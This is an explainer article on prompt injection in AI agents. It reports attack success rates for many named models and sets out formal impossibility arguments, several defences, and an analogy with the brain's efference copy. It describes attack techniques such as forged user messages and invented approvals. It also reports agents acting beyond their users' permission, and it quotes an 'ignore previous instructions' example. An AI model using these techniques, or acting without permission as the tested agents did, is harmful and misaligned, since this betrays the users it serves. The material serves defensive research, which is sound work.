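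OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection reverse Gray Swan's ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic. Luna is the most resistant in OpenAI's tests, followed by Terra at 3.32% and then Sol. OpenAI published its figures in August, ten days after Anthropic's, and the two companies used different attacks and tasks. A buyer choosing between models needs results from the same test, preferably one with tasks similar to the buyer's own.

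In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the models' ranking also changes with the kind of work. In the next table, the percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the fraction is the share of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser. All the models could reason before acting, and none had extra safeguards. The three columns come from different tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

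| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.54% (1/14) | 3.70% (11/129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 0.93% (9/129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.82% (4/14) | 29.7% (71/129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23/40) | 7.14% (7/14) | 31.5% (81/129) |

Opus 5 is far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three tests, but Sonnet 5 did best in two of them. Mythos 5 was second best in coding but almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 in the browser.

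The coding figures may be somewhat too low. Anthropic tested the new models with a version of Shade that had been tuned on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. An attacker tuned against Opus 5 itself might have found more weaknesses.

Anthropic's products add safeguards around the model, including detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the coding test, the detectors cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to four. For Mythos 5, they slightly lowered the success rate, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from eight to 11. The detectors are unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable, so the rise is probably due to chance variation in these counts.

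In the browser test, Anthropic combined the detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Together, they stopped every attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and all but one of 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8. Without them, Opus 4.8 had failed in almost a third of attempts.

At Reflection's request, Gray Swan also used Shade to attack Beam, making up to 200 attempts on each of 85 recorded agent tasks, including coding and personal assistance. Individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could find a working attack for most tasks. This is a much weaker result than Beam's 3.1% in Reflection's fixed test might suggest. Gray Swan had trained this version of Shade against Claude models, so Reflection advises caution in comparing Beam's results with those of other models.

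Anthropic's comparison shows how the leading models scored in July, but these scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### Scores of zero

In several of these tests, no attack succeeded. Reflection warns that its zero results do not mean "a zero failure rate against other attacks or environments". The true rate could be above zero even for the same kind of attack, and a short calculation shows by how much.

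If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For large *n*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A much higher *p* would probably have produced at least one success, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on *p* when no attempt succeeds.

For Opus 5 in the browser test, counting the 129 scenarios is safer than counting the 1,290 attempts, because successful attacks cluster in the same scenarios. The upper limit on successful attacks is then 3/129, or about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Small tests rule out much less. In another Gray Swan test, Beam ignored an instruction to steal data in all five runs, but an agent that obeyed such instructions 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

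Outside the laboratories, an email assistant leaked nothing in over 6,000 attempts, but a researcher misled a coding agent in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample of attempts, despite the agent's rating of 0.00%.

The email result is impressive. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,000 attempts. But people tend to try the same familiar ideas, so the attempts were probably not independent and tested the assistant less thoroughly than 6,000 different ideas would have.

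The coding agent's rating covered only the attacks it was tested against. The researcher's sample was too small to give a precise rate, but even the low end of the range is far too high to explain by chance. Attackers need only one method the testers left out, and they can reuse it against everyone who runs the same agent.

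## Whether instructions and data can be separated at all

Most of the defences described so far try to make the model treat outside text as material to work on and never as a source of commands. This rule suits a request to summarise an email, but it fits poorly with many other requests, such as "do what this ticket asks", where the user has deliberately left part of the decision to text that someone else wrote.

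### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *context-dependent* when the right action depends on something the agent finds while it works. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay the amount on an invoice, to book a room only if the client has confirmed, or to complete a colleague's to-do list.

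Their survey covers 41 defences, collected up to October 2025. They judge that 34 cannot support such tasks, because these defences treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of actions. They also criticise five well-known benchmarks, including AgentDojo, for leaving such tasks out. This criticism is slightly overstated, since some of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES failed many of them for that reason. Still, a defence that discards outside text will look better than it should on any benchmark where the user's request already contains nearly everything the agent needs.

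The researchers then built a benchmark of context-dependent tasks, AgentPI, and tried eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One defence, Progent, stopped nearly all the attacks that made the agent call a different tool. It did little against attacks that planted a false condition, distorted a comparison or changed a detail such as an account number, because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted. Even without an attack, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks under Progent.

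*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) finds a rule against obeying outside text both too strict and too weak. The rule would stop an agent from learning to use a new service from the service's documentation, but it would not stop the agent from paying the wrong person because of a false account number, which is data and not a command. Telling instructions from data is an engineering problem, but someone also has to judge whether a particular text should influence a particular action.

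### Contextual integrity

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* uses *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, to describe that judgement. The theory holds that passing information on is appropriate when doing so fits the norms of the setting, so information is not simply private or public. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

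Each norm has five parts. Suppose a supplier emails Ana's assistant asking for a draft contract and says that Ana has already agreed to send it.

| Part | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | The supplier |
| Subject | Whose information or interests are at stake? | Ana's company |
| Type of information | What would the agent disclose or do? | Send a draft contract |
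| Transmission principle | Under what authority? | Ana's consent, if she gave it |

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend Nissenbaum's theory from information to all of an agent's actions, including those that change a shared system. They treat prompt injection as an attempt to make an inappropriate action look appropriate, usually by supplying a false value for one of the five parts. For example, an attacker can forge a role tag to falsify the sender or invent an approval to falsify the transmission principle. An attacker can also leave all five parts unchanged and argue that the action serves the user's interests, for instance by claiming that the company will lose a client unless the assistant replies at once.

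### The argument from identical evidence

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Applied to the supplier's email, their proof runs as follows:

1. The email says that Ana agreed by phone. The agent can check some facts, such as the supplier's address, but not the phone call.
2. In the honest case, Ana did agree, so the agent should send the contract.
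3. In the attack case, someone invented the phone call, so the agent should not send it.
4. Everything the agent can observe is identical in the two cases, including the results of its checks.
5. The agent therefore sends the contract with the same probability, *p*, in both cases.
6. Its chance of a mistake is *p* in the attack case and 1 − *p* in the honest case. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

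The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about how often step 4 holds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't show that every deployment has such a pair of cases, though they expect the problem to become more common as agents gain autonomy. A further check can tell the cases apart. The agent could ask Ana, or the company could require a digital signature on approvals. But each check covers only some kinds of claim, and asking Ana often would bring back the problem of careless approval.

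The 50% is also not an error rate for ordinary mail. If one such email in 1,000 is false, an agent that treats them all as true is right 99.9% of the time, even though it fails on every attack. An attacker can lower that accuracy by sending more false emails.

The proof shows that no decision-maker can always act on true claims and never on false ones when it has the same evidence for both. This applies to people as well as language models, so a human assistant who could not reach Ana would face the same choice.

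### Testing agents on context

In the same paper's experiments, agents handled such claims badly. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to act or made a neutral remark. Two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, close to guessing. The filters lacked the information they needed, because the emails contained none of the wording that these filters detect and the filters were not given the user's request.

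The researchers then had an attacker model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for reading tasks, such as a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. The attacker had three independent series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios, with feedback after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It most often forged an earlier message from the user. The best emails, unchanged, also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

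These agents had no way to check where a quoted message came from. A real email service could look in Ana's sent mail to see whether she ever wrote it, which would expose many of these forgeries. The assistant's instructions also told it to act directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first. The 96.7% figure measures how agents perform without the obvious checks, and is weaker evidence about a product that has them.

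Two more experiments involved no attacker. In one, the user allowed the agent to handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague asked for something outside that permission, either immediately or after up to ten legitimate requests. In the other, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task, which it was allowed to do, and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. The table shows how often each model acted without permission.

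| Model | Outside permission, no history | Outside permission, with history | Unapproved message, no explicit rule | Unapproved message, explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | not tested | 65% | 12% |

The explicit rule was a statement from the user that they had to approve messages to outsiders. It removed the errors in two models and most of them in the third, so these failures were avoidable. But users would have to think of the rule in advance, and people tend to delegate casually.

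### The Defense Trilemma

A different argument concerns programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that no such wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity.** Similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation.** The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness.** Every prompt is safe after rewriting.

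The theorem gives each prompt *x* a danger score *f*(*x*), which also changes smoothly, and calls a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold *τ*. It requires that both safe and unsafe prompts exist and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece, with no gap between the safe prompts and the rest.

In the simplest case of the proof, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper *D* must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, because they are all safe. These numbers approach 0.5, so *D*(0.5) must equal 0.5 because *D* is continuous. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper has let through a prompt that does not count as safe. In any connected space, the same argument applies to some prompt on the boundary. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program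 for verifying mathematics.

This failure may be harmless, because the theorem guarantees a prompt exactly at the threshold, and the designer chooses the threshold. If real harm begins at a score of 0.6, the designer can set the threshold at 0.5 and use a wrapper that lowers every higher score to exactly 0.5. This wrapper is continuous and keeps every score well below 0.6, but it also alters harmless prompts that score between 0.5 and 0.6.

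Bhatt and colleagues also prove a stronger result, under which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold. It applies when

*G* > *ℓ*(*K* + 1),

where *G* is how steeply danger rises at the boundary, *K* limits how fast the rewrites can change from one prompt to the next, and *ℓ* is the most that danger can change per unit of rewriting. In other words, danger climbs faster than the wrapper can pull it down.

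Real text does not fit the theorem's assumptions well, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens and nothing lies halfway between two neighbouring strings. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem then applies to the surface. But the troublesome point on that surface may not correspond to any text that anyone could send.

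They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. It changes an unsafe prompt *u* into some safe prompt *s* and leaves *s* as it is, so both end up as *s*. This is a much weaker restriction, since a wrapper is meant to replace attacks with harmless text. The main drawback is that the model's input no longer shows whether there was an attack, so any logging of attacks has to happen before the wrapper changes the prompt.

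Continuity is also a strange requirement for a security check, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and a filter that refuses some prompts jumps abruptly from accepting to rejecting. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample using the example with numbers: a wrapper that leaves everything below 0.5 alone and sends the rest to 0 is both complete and utility-preserving. They also ran calculations on a grid of requests for unsafe content to GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 66 of 82 tested squares were unsafe. A wrapper that could jump up to eight squares moved every unsafe prompt to a safe one.

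The theorem therefore rules out a perfect wrapper that is smooth and never refuses or alters a safe prompt. Bhatt and colleagues note that it does not cover classifiers that reject inputs, output filters, safety training, changes to the model's architecture or human review. The theorem also takes the danger score as given, but nobody can work out the score for the supplier's email from its text.

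### Finite training and endless rewording

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) want a model's decisions, such as whether to call a tool, to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how the attacker words or encodes it. They argue that a standard transformer cannot guarantee this.

Their first step is that the model cannot always recover the source of a token from its vector. If vectors from trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

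½(1 − TV),

where TV measures how different the two groups of vectors are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At 0.9, the best guess is wrong 5% of the time. Starting vectors certainly overlap, because the same words appear in both kinds of text. In the researchers' data, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in system prompts also appeared in user messages. For vectors in later layers, which include information about context, they assume some overlap instead of proving it.

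Attention carries information from untrusted text into the computation that determines the model's output. Training can correct the model's response to only finitely many wordings, and an attacker can always find another, so correct behaviour in training does not guarantee correct behaviour on new inputs.

That conclusion is sound. The proof's next step, that the model must actually fail on some rewording, does not follow, because a model can handle a case correctly without having trained on it. In the researchers' own small test, two open models refused all five attacks. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* makes a broader claim, that "general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs". The theorem supports this only if a safeguard must come with a guarantee and work entirely inside the model.

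Pant and colleagues exempt from the theorem designs that enforce separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or a policy check outside the model. These designs are not necessarily secure. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example, but its models still followed some of the injections in every test of indirect attacks. The property that Pant and colleagues want also would not stop a false approval, because a false approval misleads through its meaning rather than its wording.

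### Guarantees for restricted agents

An agent can follow outside instructions without giving them the user's full authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web browser, which runs code from many strangers but limits what each piece can reach. The comparison is imperfect because the source of an instruction to an agent is often unclear, while a script in a browser can usually be traced to the address it came from. David C recommends a simple version of these limits, close to Biba's 1977 integrity rule, in which a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges.

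Such limits can be guaranteed, as CaMeL's are, because software outside the model enforces them. The three impossibility arguments don't apply to these guarantees. A rule that the agent may never send contracts to outsiders holds whether or not Ana made the phone call, though it also blocks honest requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a guarantee covers only what the policy specifies, and that nobody can yet reliably verify that a policy matches what the user meant.

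### Low rates without a guarantee

Other defences allow some failures so that agents can be more useful. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets outside text influence an action if the text has proper support. If a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, ARGUS lets the agent take the amount from the bill. If the bill also contains a request for a second payment "per compliance policy", ARGUS checks for evidence that the agent has retrieved such a policy. If there is none, it marks the claim as unsupported.

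ARGUS records which texts led to which actions. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS checks whether the supported passages alone justify the details of the action, and whether the action stays within the user's original task. These checks are made by language models, which can make mistakes.

The researchers tested it on AgentLure, a set of 40 context-dependent tasks with eight attacks on each. The agent and the defence both used GPT-4o-mini, and each attack had one attempt.

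| Defence | Attack success | Tasks done, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% |
| Markers around outside text | 34.7% | 92.5% |
| Tools chosen from the user's request | 8.8% | 65.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |

MELON runs each task a second time with the user's request masked and looks for actions that appear both times. It stopped more attacks than ARGUS but caused far more ordinary tasks to fail. The test had only 40 tasks, and ARGUS completed two fewer than were completed with no defence.

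When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, the success rate rose to 5.9%. They submitted only one final version of each attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The success rate rose most for attacks passed from one agent to another, from 2.5% to 15%. Under the original attacks, the agent with ARGUS completed only 34.1% of the users' tasks, so it often stopped an attack without finishing what the user had asked for. Still, Weng and colleagues show that a defence can use outside text and stop most attacks that exploit it, at least on this model.

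Whether such a rate is good enough depends on what a successful attack can do. Suppose 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds and an agent faces 1,000 attacks a month. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to $50, the company should expect to lose at most about $50 a month. If it can transfer $1 million at a time, the expected loss could reach about $1 million a month. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may reveal the attackers before they succeed.

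## Telling one's own signals from the world's

Like language models, animals take in signals from several sources at once. A singing cricket is exposed to its own chirps and other nearby sounds, and its nervous system suppresses its response to the chirps. Human brains do something similar with touch. They rely partly on an *efference copy*, an internal copy of a motor command that the brain uses to predict the sensations the movement will cause. Several researchers have compared this mechanism with how language models handle their own output, and one team has connected it to prompt injection.

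### From command to cancellation

Suppose Ana presses on her left index finger with her right one. *Methodological considerations for the force-matching task* describes what happens in her brain:

1. **Command.** Her brain sends a motor command to the muscles of her right hand and keeps a copy.
2. **Prediction.** An internal model uses the copy to predict how the press will feel on her left finger.
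3. **Comparison.** Touch signals arrive from the left finger, and her brain compares them with the prediction.
4. **Cancellation.** Her brain partly cancels the sensation it predicted, so the press feels weaker than the same press from somebody else.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that the remaining sensations are more likely to come from outside events, such as a drawer closing on the finger.

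The comparison in step 3 gives a *prediction error*:

prediction error = observed − predicted.

Brains also use prediction errors to correct their expectations. In a theory called *active inference*, which *Active inference goes to school* summarises, the brain constantly predicts its own input, and the errors lead to revised predictions and new actions. Some signals are more reliable than others, so they should count for more. For a single quantity, a simple version of the update is

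new estimate = predicted + *w* × (observed − predicted),

where *w* is the observation's share of the combined reliability of the observation and the prediction.

For example, Ana picks up a milk carton that she expects to weigh 1,000 grams, and it feels like 600. The prediction error is −400 grams. If the feeling in her hand is three times as reliable as her expectation, *w* is 0.75 and her new estimate is 700 grams. If thick gloves make her expectation three times as reliable as the feeling, *w* is 0.25 and the estimate is 900 grams.

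Researchers describe the cancellation step in different ways. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* proposes that the brain scales the sensation down instead of subtracting the prediction from it. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* reproduces the effect in a simulation where the brain has less confidence in sensations it caused.

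### Pressing and tickling

Researchers measure the effect with a force-matching task. A motor presses briefly on a participant's left index finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* summarises the usual finding that people who press with their own right finger consistently press too hard, because their own press feels weaker than the motor's did. People who use a slider to control the motor match the force accurately.

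Participants know they cause the force in both versions, so knowing who caused a sensation is not enough to weaken it. The brain seems to need a familiar link between the movement and the touch, and moving a slider sideways does not normally press on one's finger.

The same weakening may help explain why fights escalate. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people apply force to each other's fingers, tit for tat. They concluded that when two children each insist the other hit harder, both are truthfully reporting what they felt.

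*Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes a machine that Weiskrantz and colleagues built to separate the effect of a motor command from that of the movement itself. The machine tickled people least when they moved it themselves and most when another person did. The effect was in between when the participant's hand moved passively, without a motor command. The command therefore matters, but the brain also uses the feeling of the moving hand.

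The predictions can adapt too. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, people moved one of two linked robots and felt the other stroke their arm, either at once or 150 milliseconds later. They quickly learned to predict the delay, and quickly unlearned it.

Tickling is a less precise measure than force matching. In *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, Kilteni (2025) notes that researchers use the word for two sensations and rarely specify which one they are studying. People can easily give themselves the light, itchy kind with a feather, but not the kind that makes them laugh. Kilteni adds that scientists still do not fully understand why.

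Some people's brains make this distinction less clearly. Kilteni reports that patients who hear voices, or who feel that an outside force controls their actions, find their own touch about as ticklish as someone else's. *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* reports a milder version of this link among about 30 healthy volunteers. Neither result shows that poor prediction causes the delusions.

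### When a model's output becomes its input

A language model's output becomes part of its input, because each token it generates is added to the same sequence. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare this to a person who cannot distinguish their own actions from external influences, as in the psychiatric condition called delusion of control. They suggest that marking the model's own text might help.

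The comparison is loose, because chat models already have a role tag for their own messages. But *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a specific mistake that a model can make when it treats its own output like any other input. In the paper's example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

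The model then has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it calculates

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain of winning, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The calculation above is called *conditioning*, which means treating an event as evidence about what caused it. The correct method is *intervening*, which treats the choice as something the model did without knowing where the prize was:

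P(prize in 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The "do" means that the choice says nothing about its causes. The model can still learn from the result when it opens the box.

Self-delusion can also persist after the model sees results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert happens to pick machine 3 twice. The table, calculated from their figures, shows the probability the model should then give to machine 3 being the best.

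| What has happened | Conditioning on its own choices | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| Picked machine 3 twice, results unknown | 90% | 20% |
| Both picks lost | 50% | 3% |
| Both picks won | 99% | 69% |

In the second row, the conditioning model's weights are 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 for machine 3 and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for the other four combined, so it assigns machine 3 a 90% probability of being the best. Even after two losses, it assigns machine 3 the same probability as all the others combined.

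Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. With conditioning, the model mostly played the wrong machine in two runs, but with intervening, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. They also compare this with the brain, where an efference copy stops the sensory system from mistaking a person's own actions for events in the environment.

### Self-delusion in language models

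*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, that guess is part of the model's input, as a sentence naming Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences usually know the answer, so the model may treat its own guess as good evidence and build on it.

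Ortega and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes this error, and they saw it shrink in simple games. Chat assistants are also trained on their own outputs, so they may be less prone to the error than models trained only to predict text. Ortega and colleagues add that the error matters little when the rest of the input makes the situation clear.

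Real models sometimes perform worse after reading their own replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) studied maths problems that the user revealed over several turns. Deleting the model's earlier replies restored part of the performance lost by splitting up the problem. In some conversations, a detail the model invented early on led to a wrong final answer.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations, which raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 64% of 237 conversations where splitting up the task had hurt performance, replacing a single reply improved the result, though most individual replacements changed nothing.

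Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns. When the researchers put wrong totals in a model's earlier replies, the model made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

These results are consistent with self-delusion, but also with a simpler explanation. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, and that text with many errors tends to be followed by more errors.

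### Do models mark their own words?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for an internal mark that would distinguish a model's own messages from those of others. They put the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and compared the activations in 25 open models. In 13 models, the assistant version clearly differed from the other two. Seven of these could also correctly answer that they had written the message, while none of the 12 models without the mark could.

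The researchers then edited the mark in six models. When they replaced it with the values from a user message, the models mostly stopped identifying the assistant's message as their own. The reverse edit made the models more likely to identify a user's message as their own, though the size of this effect varied widely.

The researchers compare the mark to an efference copy. They say that adding it to someone else's text creates the kind of confusion that prompt injection exploits, but they did not test any injection attacks.

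The brain's efference copy comes from the command itself, whereas the mark showed only which role the software had assigned to the test messages, none of which the model had generated. The mark can also depend on small details of formatting. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning, removing an empty reasoning section that the software normally adds to earlier replies cut the probability that the model claimed those replies as its own from 79% to 10%.

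Other experiments found something closer to an efference copy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next token with more confidence when reading its own answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, this was true even when the researchers put the text in a user message or removed the tags. The version of Llama without assistant training showed no such difference.

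Part of the effect seems to come from surprise, a kind of prediction error that measures how unlikely each incoming token was under the model's previous prediction. When the researchers increased the model's internal signal for surprise, its next predictions became less certain.

Models also seem to form an intention before they answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food, then started its reply for it with "Haggis is". The model was less certain about what came next than when the user had asked about haggis, and it could often report that someone else had started the reply. But when they replaced the stored activations for the original request with those for a question about haggis, it stopped reporting this.

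*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test with Claude models. The researchers made a model "say" an unrelated word and asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. If they had added the word's concept to its activations beforehand, it more often said the word was intentional. Adding the concept afterwards had no similar effect.

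These models therefore seem to compare text with an earlier internal state, much as the brain compares a sensation with a prediction. But that state depends on the context window, so hostile text that arrives earlier can shape it. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and they do not know how the effect works in agents, where the model's own text alternates with tool output.

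### Does a model need to act in the world?

Some researchers think the more important difference is that animals learn by acting. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that living things constantly test their models of the world by intervening in it. They call this "essential" to genuine understanding and contrast it with the passive learning of generative AI.

In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues were more cautious. They still argue that people learn about the world before they attach words to it, while most AI systems for robots start with language. But they write that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. Many biological details may prove unnecessary, and active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of some things, such as space.

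Kulveit and colleagues called the gap a matter of degree in response to an early version of the 2024 argument. Language models already affect the world, for example when people follow their plans or publish their text. The main thing missing in 2023 was fast feedback about the results, because developers trained a new model only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected this gap to shrink as developers trained models on conversations with users or updated them continuously.

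They also explain why action might help a system identify itself. A person watching dozens of security camera feeds might struggle to tell which one shows them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but so would waving a hand and seeing which picture changes.

Agents can now do something similar within a task, because they see the result of each tool call before choosing the next. Seeing those results is only part of the feedback Kulveit and colleagues had in mind, since it does not by itself change the model's training.

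Recent experiments give each side some support. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models began to recognise their own text after training on fixed examples, so they did not need to learn from the results of their own actions. But Qwen3.8-27B marks its own messages, while two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not. The researchers behind this second finding suspect that training as an agent creates the mark, but they have not tested the idea. Neither result settles whether models have the genuine understanding that Pezzulo and colleagues wrote about in 2024.

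### What this would mean for security

An efference copy, the brain's internal copy of a motor command, is secure in the sense that outsiders cannot write to it. A stranger can press on a person's finger but cannot send the motor command from that person's brain. A language model has no private channel protected in this way.

Developers could build something similar. The software that runs a model can track which tokens the model generated, and could keep a record of them outside the context window. None of the studies above tested such a record against attacks, so its value for security is inferred from how it would work.

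The main limitation is that an efference copy distinguishes a system's own signals from external ones, while prompt injection usually depends on confusing two external sources. Ana's request and her colleague's email both come from outside the assistant, so even a perfect record of the assistant's own words would give it no reason to obey Ana and ignore the joke about penguins.

| Text in the context window | What a perfect record would show | Would it help? |
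|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Not the model's own | No, the model still has to know that Ana has authority |
| A command in her colleague's email | Not the model's own | No, it gets the same label as Ana's request |
| Forged reasoning in a web page | Not the model's own | Yes, it exposes the forgery |
| A note the model saved because an injection told it to | The model's own | No, the label could make the note seem more trustworthy |

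The last row matters for agents, which write plans, summaries and memories and reread them later. If hostile text influenced a note, the model still wrote it. Microsoft's FIDES would handle this case better, because the note would inherit the untrusted label of the text that influenced it.

Measurements of the internal mark point to the same limitation. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between an assistant message and an outside one was almost as strong at the end of the text as at the start, while the difference between a user message and a system message shrank by half. The test did not include tool output, but it suggests that a model can mark its own words well while separating two outside sources less clearly.

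A record of the model's own words would still be useful against attacks that imitate the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that developers could use a model's internal recognition of its own words to defend against jailbreaks in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. The same idea might help against forged reasoning, although they did not test that.

### How people decide whom to trust

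People can't rely on an efference copy to judge other speakers either. When Ana reads a letter, the copy helps her brain tell that her own eyes are moving, but not whether the letter is honest. To judge that, she needs to know who sent it, what they want and whether the request is normal.

In a January 2026 essay for Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan describe what people rely on instead. Instinct gives people a sense of risk, especially when something would be hard to undo. Experience with others teaches them whom to trust, and workplaces add training, approvals and managers to consult. People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong.

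Schneier and Raghavan give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, even though both requests come in the same voice through the same window. An unsure worker can also ask the boss, whereas Schneier and Raghavan argue that a language model tends to just decide. They attribute this overconfidence to training choices, so developers may be able to reduce it.

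These defences often fail when someone changes the context. In the "big store" frauds of the 1930s, teams of criminals built fake businesses to convince their victims. Online fraudsters now spend a long time building trust before they ask for money. These methods resemble the attacks on email assistants in which the attacker invented an earlier message from the user, because the request would seem reasonable if the invented background were true.

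People may also break rules they know when someone claims authority. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man who said he was a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers were wrong about who was speaking and what authority he had, but they did not mistake his voice for their own.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current language models are "far more gullible than people". This fits the simple tricks they describe, such as flattery and false urgency, but their essay doesn't report how often the same deception works on people or on models. The phone calls also show that human judgement alone is a poor template for a secure agent. A rule against searching any employee because of a phone call would have prevented the searches, whoever was calling.

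## Robots that read text and robots that predict

Some robots use a language model to plan their movements, and their cameras pick up any writing in the room. These robots can therefore obey instructions written by a stranger, as an email assistant can. But a robot also moves physical things, so it can predict what it should see next and check whether that happens. Researchers have tested both the weakness and this possible safeguard.

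### Robots that obey signs

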